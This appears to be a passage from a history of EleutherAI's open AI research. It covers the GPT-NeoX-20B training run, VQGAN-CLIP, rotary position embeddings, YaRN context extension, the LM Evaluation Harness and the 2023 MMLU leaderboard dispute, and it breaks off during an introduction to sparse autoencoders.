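The team had planned to release the model at the end of 2021, a year after the Pile. But the loss curve looked odd, and the model was improving faster than they had expected. At about 300 billion tokens, roughly the amount OpenAI had used for GPT-3, the run reached the end of the Pile. Standard practice was to stop after one full pass, or epoch, partly for fear that a model would memorise repeated text instead of learning from it. Komatsuzaki, who had helped make GPT-J, had written a 2019 paper called *One Epoch Is All You Need*.

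The team continued training anyway to see what would happen. They tracked the loss on held-out text, which should rise if a model is memorising. The loss kept falling, and test scores kept improving. EleutherAI said training ended in late January 2022, after 400 billion tokens, although the step count and batch size in the paper imply about 470 billion.

A few months later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Chinchilla study, which showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. EleutherAI said it had "completely by happenstance" trained the first model with the balance DeepMind recommended. Its members had seen something not yet in the literature and acted sensibly on it, but they did not know why it worked. They also had no second run to compare, so they could not tell whether new text would have helped more than repeated text.

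### The merging bug and the scores

The team had trained the model in pieces on several GPUs, and its code for merging the pieces had a bug that made the merged model perform worse. According to EleutherAI, its first announcement therefore wrongly reported that the model did worse on standard tests than FairSeq 13B, a smaller public model from Meta. Members later found the bug and avoided it by testing the unmerged model for the paper. EleutherAI did not explain what had made members suspicious, but it was still getting questions from people who found the scores disappointing.

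The size of the error is hard to establish. EleutherAI's *Announcing GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) now lists scores for the 20-billion-parameter model that are within a tenth of a percentage point of the paper's on seven language tests. Both sets of scores average about one point below FairSeq 13B's. EleutherAI may have corrected the announcement, or the bug may have done less harm than members remembered. Across a wider set of 32 evaluations, Black and colleagues found their model better than FairSeq 13B on 22, worse on four and too close to call on six.

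They also compared EleutherAI's models with the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. They used Gao's estimates of the sizes of these versions because OpenAI had not confirmed them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models saw no worked examples first.

| Test | GPT-J, 6 billion | GPT-3 Curie, about 6.7 billion | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 Davinci, about 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
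| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 67.0 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-J performed about as well as the GPT-3 model closest to it in size. OpenAI sold no GPT-3 model close in size to GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored between Curie and Davinci on most of these tests and well below Davinci on general knowledge. Black and colleagues suspected that GPT-NeoX-20B was strong in arithmetic because of the mathematics in the Pile, so that result probably reflects the choice of data more than skill in training.

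### Why the group stopped at 20 billion

By mid-2021 EleutherAI believed that its software could handle a model of 175 billion parameters and that it lacked only the hardware. According to its early guide, training GPT-3 required 3,640 petaflop-days of computing, where a petaflop-day is one day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second. The 96 GPUs used for GPT-NeoX-20B together ran at about 11.2 petaflops. At that speed, and with no crashes, they would have taken about 324 days to train GPT-3.

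It is unclear whether the volunteers could have trained a model the size of GPT-3 if they had had more GPUs. Black first told Cottier that they probably could have, but after reading a draft in which Cottier was sceptical, Black put the chance at 40 to 50 per cent. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's wider study, ranks access to computing as the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise. Meta released a 175-billion-parameter replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022. EleutherAI's success in training a model about a ninth that size doesn't show that the same skills would have been enough for its original goal.

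### How much know-how travelled

Much of what the team needed for GPT-NeoX-20B was already public. EleutherAI built on Megatron-LM, which the chip-maker NVIDIA had released in 2019 for training large models across many GPUs, and on Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Black told Cottier that he was glad to have both tools but found them frustrating and slow to work with. A student who had replicated GPT-2 exaggerated, at least for larger models, in saying that a high school student could do it with Megatron and enough money. Black and colleagues never got Megatron-11B, the poorly performing model that others had released, to run with the code supplied.

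Black and colleagues themselves played down the difficulty, arguing that the most important lesson of GPT-3 was that scaling up worked. They said the details of how to do it mattered less, because many groups had since built large models of their own. Belief in the result had mattered in the sapphire case too. But they were defending the release of their model, so they had a reason to argue that it revealed little. If they were right, training a large model took less tacit knowledge than outsiders supposed, and EleutherAI's success is weaker evidence that such knowledge can travel. The GPT-Neo period is a better test because the members had little documentation to follow.

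Leahy's attempt at GPT-2 gave the group its first chips and presumably saved it some early mistakes, but it explains little else. The group's first GPT-2-sized models still had a poor loss that it could not explain, so Leahy had not brought a working recipe.

CoreWeave's gift weakens the case less than it might seem to. It gave the volunteers the computing power to train a model of 20 billion parameters, as Google's TPUs had for the earlier models. But the volunteers didn't get their knowledge of how to use the machines from CoreWeave, which was hoping to learn that from them.

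Anthony's arrival is harder to discount. He had studied communication between GPUs for more than two years in an ordinary university laboratory, and EleutherAI benefited when he joined. As in Collins's cases, the know-how came with the person who had it, though Anthony did not have to leave Ohio. But the group could use his skill without the other members acquiring it.

Biderman has said that the team also spent a lot of time talking to researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. These conversations could have supplied details that papers leave out. If they took place online, they would be evidence that people can learn such details at a distance, but there is no detailed account of what the team learned or how well the people involved already knew one another.

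The group clearly learned something. Black, Biderman, Gao and Leahy worked on both GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B, and Biderman said that by the time the larger run began they largely knew what they were doing, though they probably also got a bit lucky. Testing and evaluation took the equivalent of 920 hours on the cluster, against 1,830 hours for training, so they did not need many attempts. This shows that people who seldom or never met could build skill together over eighteen months. However, most of that skill may have come from the same few people practicing rather than from teaching.

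The evidence for teaching is better in two other cases. The first is GPT-J's design, which passed to the larger project without a standard paper. The second is Eric Hallahan, the undergraduate who began by reading messages on the server in early 2021. A year later he was one of three lead authors on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, credited with work on the training infrastructure and rotary embeddings. He may have known more at the start than his modest account suggests, but he had not come from a laboratory that trained large language models, and hardly any existed for him to visit.

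## Techniques that spread before their papers

A new technique may fit into a few dozen lines of code that a stranger can try in an afternoon, whereas training a large model takes months and many processors. VQGAN-CLIP, a method for making pictures from written descriptions, spread through a shared code notebook a year before its paper came out. EleutherAI's members learned about rotary position embeddings, a way of representing word order in a language model, from a Chinese blog. YaRN, a way of making models handle longer texts, grew out of posts on Reddit and GitHub.

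### Steering an image generator

VQGAN-CLIP combines two models that other people had already trained. VQGAN generates an image from a grid of numbers, called a latent vector. CLIP, an OpenAI model, turns images and text into lists of numbers, which are similar when a caption fits a picture. Katherine Crowson of EleutherAI had the idea of using this similarity to correct VQGAN's images.

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, described the procedure. The program starts with an image of random noise. CLIP measures how far the image is from the user's prompt, such as "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh". The program adjusts the latent vector to reduce that mismatch, by the same rule that engineers use to train a language model, and has VQGAN draw the image again. The parameters of both models stay fixed. After about 400 rounds the picture usually fits the prompt. The full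 quantity to reduce is

loss = mismatch with the prompt + α × (average of the squared latent numbers),

where the second term, with weight α, discourages patches of unwanted texture.

Corrections based on CLIP's score for a single image were erratic, so the program makes many copies of the image, then randomly crops, flips, tilts and recolours them and averages their scores. To edit a photograph, the user starts from the photograph instead of from noise.

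VQGAN-CLIP worked well for its time. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well images matched twelve prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, and the next-best method, a version of OpenAI's GLIDE, averaged 3.3. The researchers picked the best of five images from each competing method and took the first from their own, which gave the competing methods an advantage. But they also chose the prompts, and they could test only the smaller versions of GLIDE that OpenAI had released.

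### What the notebook carried

Crowson made the method public in April 2021 as a Google Colab notebook, a web page of code that runs on Google's computers. It needed less than 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a free Google account was enough. Crowson and colleagues wrote that an image took under three minutes, but by their own timings it took about 16 minutes on the kind of processor free users could easily get.

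Users could alter the code as well as run it, and Phang and colleagues recalled that users produced many variants, some better than the original. Most of the people who extended the method worked in notebooks, and many did not think of themselves as programmers. They did not need to know why the program cropped and tilted the image. Crowson and colleagues tested these distortions separately for the paper, when people had already been using the method for a year. They found, for example, that changing the perspective made three-dimensional shapes more consistent and that adding noise helped separate the foreground from the background.

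The notebook was less help with writing prompts, which people learned from each other, often on EleutherAI's server. A member called BoneAmputee ran a bot there that made pictures for anyone who asked. The bot had produced more than 35,000 images by July 2021, and other people in the channel could see each prompt beside its result. In the server's art channel, a member called jbuster noticed that the phrase "3d render" worked well and guessed that "unreal engine" would look great. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and web captions that mention it often accompany polished images. EleutherAI recalled that members soon realised that "unreal engine" vastly improved their pictures.

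Someone who saw hundreds of prompts and pictures may have developed a feel for prompting that would be hard to write down, much as an engineer learns to read loss curves. But anyone could copy the two-word Unreal Engine trick without developing that feel.

Crowson and colleagues also learned from users, by talking to them and watching them, that many people stopped the program early, retouched the half-finished picture by hand and restarted from the edited version. The developers had not intended the program to be used this way.

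There is less evidence that Crowson's own skill passed to others. On 19 July 2021 OpenAI released some diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. According to EleutherAI, Crowson, who posted as RiversHaveWings, had a version steered by CLIP six days later. That speed suggests she understood how to steer image generators in general, beyond what was in the first notebook, but she was reusing her own experience. The original combination may not have needed much tacit knowledge. Ryan Murdock, who developed a very similar technique at the same time, tweeted that he had got results "with very little work".

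The paper came out in April 2022. EleutherAI joked that it was "a tad late" and gave no reason for the delay. Some of its contents were newer than the notebook. The team had replaced an earlier technique that was slower and gave muddier images, and GLIDE, which the paper discusses, dates only from December 2021. The method also had little need of a paper to attract users. Crowson and colleagues counted more than a dozen commercial apps built on it and over 10 million uses on a sample of websites.

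### Encoding word order by rotation

In a language model's attention step, each token has a query, a list of numbers representing the information relevant to it, and a key, a list representing the information it contains. The model multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds the results to get their dot product. The dot product is large when the two lists point in similar directions, and it determines how much weight the model gives the second token when updating the first. The dot product alone doesn't account for the tokens' positions, so GPT-3 adds a learned list of numbers for each position.

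Rotary embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. Suppose the query and key are arrows of length 1 on a flat page, the query pointing at 0° and the key at 60°, and the model rotates each by 30° per position.

- The query is token 5, so it turns by 150° and points at 150°. The key is token 3, so it turns by 90° and also points at 150°. The arrows line up, and the dot product is cos 0° = 1.
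- The same words appear a hundred places later, as tokens 105 and 103. Both arrows turn by a further 3,000°, so they still line up and the dot product is still 1.
- The key comes two places after the query, as token 7. It turns by 210° and points at 270°, which is 120° away from the query, and the dot product is cos 120° = −0.5.

The result depends on how far apart the words are and which comes first, but not on where the pair stands in the text. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, with R standing for the rotation,

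(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk).

A real query has many numbers, often 128. The model splits them into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. For a list of D numbers, with pairs counted from i = 0, pair i rotates by 10000^(−2i/D) radians per token. With 128 numbers, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

### From a Chinese blog to large laboratories

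Jianlin Su, who invented the method, studied mathematics at Sun Yat-sen University. In *Transformer Upgrade Path*, a blog post of 23 March, Su (2021) derived the formula, recommended a fast way to program it and linked to working code. He also reported that he had let the model learn the rotation speeds, found that they barely changed, and gone back to fixed ones. A journal article might well have left out this failed experiment, but reporting it could save readers some time.

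Su's own evidence was modest. On a Chinese test of matching legal cases, his model scored 68.3 per cent when it read 512 tokens, against 68.1 per cent for a similar model with ordinary position embeddings. Su's model reached 69.8 per cent when it read 1,024 tokens.

EleutherAI's members read Su's posts and tried the method in several of their own programs. They published the results in April 2021 in *rotary embeddings*, a blog post meant to bring the work to a wider academic audience. The table shows the models' loss on text they had not seen.

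| Model and text | Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | Learned distances, as in Google's T5 | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 125 million parameters, web text | 2.809 | 2.801 | 2.759 |
| About 1.4 billion parameters, the Pile | 2.240 | 2.223 | 2.173 |

In EleutherAI's tests, the larger model learned about 30 per cent faster with rotary embeddings than with GPT-3's method, and 10 to 20 per cent faster than with T5's. Rotary embeddings added only 1 to 3 per cent to the running time. EleutherAI reported one loss for each method, with no margin of error, but rotary embeddings did better at both model sizes and in two separate programs.

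These tests mattered because, as EleutherAI's members noted, researchers had published a great many supposed improvements to this kind of model, and few of them worked in other people's code. Su's formula was already explicit, but readers elsewhere still needed a reason to believe it was worth trying. EleutherAI also explained how the method differed from an older one based on sines and cosines, which many of its own members had asked about at first. A newcomer would probably have had the same question and could now find the answer without asking anyone.

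The post included code from two of EleutherAI's programs, which contained details missing from the mathematics. A comment in one program warned that writing a line the more natural way would trigger a bug in older versions of PyTorch. One program paired neighbouring numbers, as in the formula, while the other paired the first half of the list with the second half. Either pairing works if the model uses it throughout, but a model trained with one and run with the other would produce nonsense. EleutherAI did not point this out, so readers had to notice it in the code.

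EleutherAI mentioned reading Su's posts but did not mention asking him anything. The case therefore shows how much people can learn from a derivation and working code without personal contact, but it provides little evidence about tacit knowledge.

Ben Wang, who co-wrote the blog post, used rotary embeddings in GPT-J in June 2021. A later EleutherAI post lists Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA among the models that adopted them. Engineers at those companies could have learned of the method from Su's paper, which also came out in April 2021, or from EleutherAI's blog post and code. In 2025, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* that most large language models used rotary embeddings. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, described them as a core component of models for language,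 vision and 3D.

### Stretching the context window

A model's context window is the longest text it can handle, and its training sets the limit. For the first LLaMA models, the limit was 2,048 tokens. These models encode each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, and the slowest pair turns by only about 14° over that distance. In a longer text, that pair reaches angles that did not occur in training.

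In mid-2023 a developer known as kaiokendev tried dividing every token's position by a fixed number. If that number is 4, token 8,000 gets the rotation that token 2,000 used to have, and the longer text fits into the range the model was trained on. Researchers at Meta proposed the same idea at almost the same time and tested it much more thoroughly. Neighbouring tokens end up only a quarter of a step apart, so the model needs more training to distinguish them reliably.

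Shortly afterwards someone calling himself bloc97 proposed on Reddit to slow down mainly the slow pairs. To stretch the window by a factor s, he replaced the 10,000 in the formula for the speeds with 10,000 × s^(D/(D−2)). The fastest pair then keeps its speed and the slowest becomes s times slower. This worked without any further training, but after further training it did worse than kaiokendev's method. He posted a fix on GitHub that treats each pair according to r, the number of turns it makes within the original window:

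new speed = old speed × (γ + (1 − γ)/s).

In LLaMA models, a pair of dimensions that makes more than 32 turns over the original context length keeps its rotation speed, while a pair that makes less than one turn is slowed by s, the factor by which the context is extended. Between those limits, the share of its speed that a pair keeps rises steadily with the number of turns. If s is 16, for example, a pair that makes 16.5 turns keeps about 53 per cent of its speed. Another Reddit user, emozilla, suggested increasing s gradually as the text grows.

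Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) wrote up this work in *YaRN* at the end of August. The first two authors gave "bloc" and "emozilla" as their email names, and a third, Honglu Fan, belonged to EleutherAI. YaRN combines the GitHub fix with one new step, which multiplies the attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², or about 1.6 when s is 16. The team found this formula by fitting a curve to experimental results.

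Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend the context window of the smallest Llama 2 model from 4,096 tokens to 131,072. This took 600 steps of further training, on passages no longer than about 65,000 tokens. On ten long documents, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.56 with 8,192 tokens of text to 2.37 with 131,072, so it was still benefiting from the extra text. After the extension, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 41.7, down from 43.8. Peng and colleagues reported that YaRN needed a tenth of the text and 40 per cent of the training steps of earlier methods.

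Two companies had adopted the forum methods before the paper came out. According to Peng and colleagues, Meta's Code Llama used bloc97's first version and Alibaba's Qwen 7B used emozilla's.

The paper was an incomplete guide. Its main text gives kaiokendev's rule as multiplying each position by s, but the correct rule, shown in the appendix, is to divide by s. EleutherAI also warned in its later post that the settings for Llama 2 might not suit other models. Mistral 7B, for example, required 0.07 instead of 0.1 in the formula for attention scores. EleutherAI advised readers to find their own values with a few small training runs, so applying the method still took some trial and error after publication.

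### Asking bloc97

Su saw the Reddit post and published an analysis, *Transformer Path to Upgrade*, on 6 July 2023, about a week after the post appeared. He compared the problem to a machine that can read only three digits, so it can't represent 1,749 in base 10. Halving the number to 874.5 makes it fit, but consecutive whole numbers are then only half a step apart in the last digit. Writing it in base 16, as the digits 6, 13 and 5, also makes it fit and keeps whole numbers a full step apart. Su argued that rotary embeddings work much like the digits of a number, and that bloc97 had in effect changed the base.

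He tested the method on a model trained on texts of 512 tokens, and it scored 49 per cent. On ordinary texts of 4,096 tokens, the unmodified model scored 23 per cent, kaiokendev's method without further training 14 per cent, and bloc97's 39 per cent.

Su also asked bloc97 how he had arrived at the formula. The Reddit post called the method "NTK-aware", after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. Su found that the theory reflected bloc97's academic background more than anything the method required. The derivation was simple, since the formula only had to leave the fast pairs alone and squeeze the slow ones. Su told his readers that any formula that did this should work and encouraged them to look for others.

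Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of someone learning by asking the maker. The post had given Su a formula, and the answer gave him a principle for designing new ones. He did not say how they communicated, but nothing suggests that they met. The case is still weak evidence that tacit knowledge can travel online, because bloc97 could state the principle as soon as somebody asked, and Su had invented rotary embeddings and worked out almost the same formula himself. Su later generalised the method and decided that this approach had reached its limit. On 7 August he proposed a different one in *Transformer Upgrade Road* (Su, 2023), and Peng and colleagues discussed it in their paper.

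Programmers could question bloc97 too. In the GitHub thread *llama*, cebtenzzre (2023) was already adding the GitHub fix to llama.cpp, a program for running language models, when the YaRN paper came out. By then, someone in the thread had explained that the second Reddit method existed because the first failed in further training. When cebtenzzre reported that invalid numbers were getting into the calculation somewhere and crashing the program, bloc97 replied in the thread, giving the sort of help that the laser builders had got by telephone.

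### Who got the credit

When ideas spread this quickly, their authors can easily go uncredited. EleutherAI asked readers of its post on rotary embeddings to cite Su's paper for the method, and gave a separate citation for the post. Its members had trouble getting credit for their own part. To correct the record, Phang and colleagues cited a 2021 tweet by Biderman about how good rotary embeddings were.

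Peng and colleagues cited the Reddit posts, the GitHub fix and kaiokendev's blog under their authors' pseudonyms. They also pointed out that Meta had used bloc97's method in Code Llama under another name, "adjusted base frequency". Meta's version raised the 10,000 in the formula to 1 million, a change its researchers could have thought of independently, as they seem to have done with kaiokendev's idea. The date of a Reddit post can show who published an idea first, but not where a later user got it.

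Murdock had tweeted about his combination of VQGAN and CLIP but had not released the method. Crowson and colleagues invited him to co-author their paper. He declined, and they credited him in the acknowledgements.

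## The evaluation harness: writing down how to score a model

A language model's score on a test depends partly on how the tester reads its answers. EleutherAI's members learned how much this matters while testing GPT-NeoX-20B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They could check whether the model favoured the letter of the right answer, such as "C", or its full text, such as "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk". EleutherAI recalled that checking the full text improved results by about as much as going from a model with 6.7 billion parameters to one with 175 billion.

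Papers often left out the choices involved in scoring a model. EleutherAI's members wrote theirs into a shared program, the LM Evaluation Harness, which runs a model through a test and calculates the score.

### Scoring the letter and scoring the answer

Because a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, a tester can score a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. The tester feeds in the question, adds one of the possible answers, and reads off the probability of each token in that answer. For a question x and an answer y of m tokens,

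log P(y given x) = Σ log p(token *i* of y, given x and the earlier tokens of y), for *i* from 1 to m.

The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice.

Suppose a tester asks two imaginary models which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. The table shows the probability each model gives to the letter and to the full answer.

| Option | Model 1, letter | Model 1, answer | Model 2, letter | Model 2, answer |
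|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oxygen | 0.20 | **0.10** | **0.30** | 0.05 |
| B. Nitrogen | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C. Carbon dioxide | **0.50** | 0.09 | 0.22 | **0.27** |
| D. Helium | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

If the tester scores letters, Model 1 gets the question right and Model 2 gets it wrong. Scoring full answers reverses the result, because Model 1 then chooses oxygen and Model 2 chooses the right answer. If most of the test went like this, the scoring method would determine which model ranked higher.

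Model 1 gets the full answer wrong partly because "Carbon dioxide" is two tokens long. It gives "Carbon" a probability of 0.12 and then "dioxide" 0.75, which multiply to 0.09. Each extra token lowers the probability, so testers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. For carbon dioxide that gives −2.41 ÷ 2 = −1.20, which is higher than oxygen's −2.30, so Model 1 is now right. This score depends on how each model splits text into tokens, so the harness can also divide by the number of bytes. Another option subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

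OpenAI described the basic method in an appendix to its GPT-3 paper. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) points out that by 2024 researchers commonly used several refinements that were not in that appendix. The paper aims to write down the field's "tacit or folk knowledge" about evaluation. Most of this was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since the people who had it could describe it if they took the trouble.

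### What a task file fixes

The harness has a short configuration file for each task. The file specifies the dataset, the wording of the prompt, the correct answer, the strings to score, how to calculate the result and a version number. In the MMLU file, one line lists the letters A to D as the strings to score. Replacing that list with the word "choices" makes the harness score the full answers instead. Researchers who prefer another method can change the line and publish their file.

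The code also handles details that a newcomer could easily miss. Almost every question in ARC, a school science test, has four options, but one has five. MMLU's official program averages over all the questions, and averaging the 57 subject scores instead can change the result by several percentage points. A space at the end of a prompt can also affect the score. People who run the harness get the benefit of this work without knowing about the details.

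Getting the details right still required asking other people. Biderman and colleagues wrote that no task was truly trivial to implement and that they often had to ask a test's creators what they had intended. The paper's 30 authors listed 20 affiliations, so they probably pooled much of their knowledge online, but they did not say who taught whom.

When researchers disagreed about how to run a test, the harness team first looked for a method that model developers agreed on. If there was none, it used the test's official code if that was clear, then any method that evaluators agreed on, and finally its own preference among the common methods. It put developers first partly because they were hard to persuade and often kept their models private, so anyone who wanted a comparable score had to copy their method. A task file may therefore record a convention rather than the best way to run the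 test.

Users still choose the model, the tests, the software that runs the model, the numerical precision and the batch size. *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), EleutherAI's guide to the May 2026 version, warns that vLLM, a fast program for running models, occasionally gives different output from Hugging Face's software. The developers treat Hugging Face's software as the reference and supply a script for comparing the two.

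Anyone can propose a correction on GitHub. The release notes by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, credit 26 first-time contributors to that version. Two of them fixed a rule that had deleted bracketed text, including mathematics, from the answers in GPQA, a difficult science test. One of the two, who posts as Chessing234, made 13 changes in all, including a fix to a reading test whose prompt had left out the question. These corrections show that strangers could find mistakes by reading the code, though by 2026 an AI coding tool could have done much of the searching. They also show the danger of sharing code, since an error in a task file affects everyone who uses it, whereas a laboratory that misplaced its capacitor spoiled only its own laser.

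### The leaderboard dispute of 2023

Hugging Face used the harness to run its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard also ranked Falcon, a newer model, above it. According to Analytics India Magazine, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the ranking, and Yao Fu, another researcher, ran MMLU independently and found that LLaMA did better.

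Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU. The original program, from the test's creators at Berkeley, compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, required the correct letter to be the model's most likely next token out of its whole vocabulary. The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether they named the subject. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages.

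| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The larger Falcon model beat the largest LLaMA only in the harness, which scored full answers rather than letters. GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing when it had to give a letter. Scoring full answers raised its result by about seven points but lowered the largest LLaMA's by about 15. EleutherAI's early finding that full answers gave better results therefore did not hold for stronger models.

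Biderman and colleagues later examined GPT-NeoX-20B's outputs and concluded that it often failed to follow the letter format. On the easier part of ARC, the model scored 72.4 per cent when they compared full answers without listing the options in the prompt, and 26.5 per cent when they listed the options and scored letters.

Hugging Face could find the differences by reading the three programs, but it also questioned people who had worked on LLaMA and Falcon. The contributor ollmer then changed the harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. In a discussion on Hugging Face, users also traced LLaMA's low scores to how the harness turned text into tokens. It apparently processed the prompt and the answer separately, which can produce different tokens from processing them together. It is unclear how much of the gap each problem caused. In later tests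 by Biderman and colleagues, scoring full answers instead of letters lowered Mistral 7B's MMLU score from 58.6 to 48.3 per cent.

Sharing the harness didn't guarantee matching results. In Hugging Face's *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), a user who had run the recommended version could not reproduce the leaderboard's total. Hugging Face replied that it processed the results with its own code and averaged the subject scores, which is not how MMLU's official program calculates the total.

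### From advice to shared records

In their 2024 paper, Biderman and colleagues advised researchers to publish their exact prompts and, if possible, their evaluation code. They also recommended releasing the model's answers, so that others could rescore them without paying to run the model again. They advised against tuning prompts to favour one model, and against copying scores from other papers unless researchers could confirm that the same code had produced them. The team also asked for measures of uncertainty, and had set the harness to report a standard error by default.

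Model developers had a reason to ignore this advice, because a high score helps attract customers and investors. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. Many companies also withheld the probabilities that the harness needed for its usual multiple-choice method. To test these models, testers had to let the model write an answer and use separate code to extract its choice.

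The EvalEval Coalition, hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, works on how people report evaluations. In February 2026 it launched Every Eval Ever, a public database with a common format for results. The paper *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. Each record has fields for who ran the test, the software and the settings. The database can hold both of LLaMA's disputed scores, 63.7 and 48.8, each with the name of the program that produced it, and its maintainers don't decide which is correct.

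To see what they could learn from the common format, Batzner and colleagues ran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared their results with Stanford's. For one test, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, their set of questions had no overlap with Stanford's, even though the data, instructions and random seed were the same. A newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different products.

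Stanford's HELM gave one model a score of zero on a reasoning test and recorded all its answers as empty. The model had written something each time, but its text began with a new line, which HELM treated as the end of the answer. The researchers could see from the shared records that something was wrong, but they had to examine HELM's own files to find the cause.

Most public results omit the information needed for that kind of check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), another EvalEval project, examined about 50,000 combinations of model, test and measure, and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting that the project considered necessary to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The 96.5 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem,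 since a multiple-choice score calculated from probabilities needs neither setting. But in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold.

### Knowing when to doubt a score

A program can repeat a scoring method without anyone knowing whether the result makes sense. Users questioned LLaMA's score because they had a published one to compare it with. In Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user examined Mistral 7B's answers on DROP, a reading test. The model had correctly answered "10" and then written another passage, and the leaderboard had marked the whole text wrong. Hugging Face confirmed the fault and said it had found others.

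Biderman and colleagues advised testers to read a small batch of answers before a large run. That would have exposed the DROP problem, but a beginner might still not know which oddities mattered. The researchers also speculated that if letter scoring had been standard when EleutherAI trained its early models, the group might have blamed the low scores on the Pile, its training data, and wasted a great deal of work and computing time.

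Judging whether a test measures anything useful is harder still. Biderman and colleagues cited research showing that models could look less biased on standard tests and still show strong bias in realistic uses such as medicine. They also reported that people had trained models to suit the leaderboard's question format without making them more capable. Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests in 2024. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained that models had reached human scores on some of the tests and that some newer models had probably seen the questions, or similar ones, in training. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

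The harness team left the choice of tests to users. EleutherAI still lists among its research subjects what tests measure and when they become too easy to be useful. According to Biderman and colleagues, people who worked with language models often trusted their impression from an hour of using a model at least as much as its test scores. Some researchers have tried to turn such impressions into a method. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and its rankings often differ from those of standard tests.

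## Replicating sparse autoencoders and sharing interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers study how a model reaches its answers by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2023 Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham, who coordinated their work on EleutherAI's server, rebuilt a technique for this called the sparse autoencoder. A company had described the technique but kept its code private. Within months, Riggs and Cunningham had written a widely cited paper with three colleagues.

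### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The simplest way to study a network's activations is to look at one neuron, a single number, at a time, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features, such as whether a text is in Korean, than it has neurons. Each feature then has its own direction across many neurons.

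Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three features as arrows of length 1 pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the two neurons have the values (−1, 1.73). The dot products of this pair with the three arrows are −1, 2 and −1. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives 0, 2 and 0, which are the correct strengths. But if the first two features are both present with strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is half the correct strength for each. Superposition works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

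A researcher sees the activations but not the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find them. For a list of activations x, it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc,

where each row of M is one arrow, b is an adjustable offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list c gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training adjusts M and b to lower

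loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × Σ|cᵢ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and α sets its weight.

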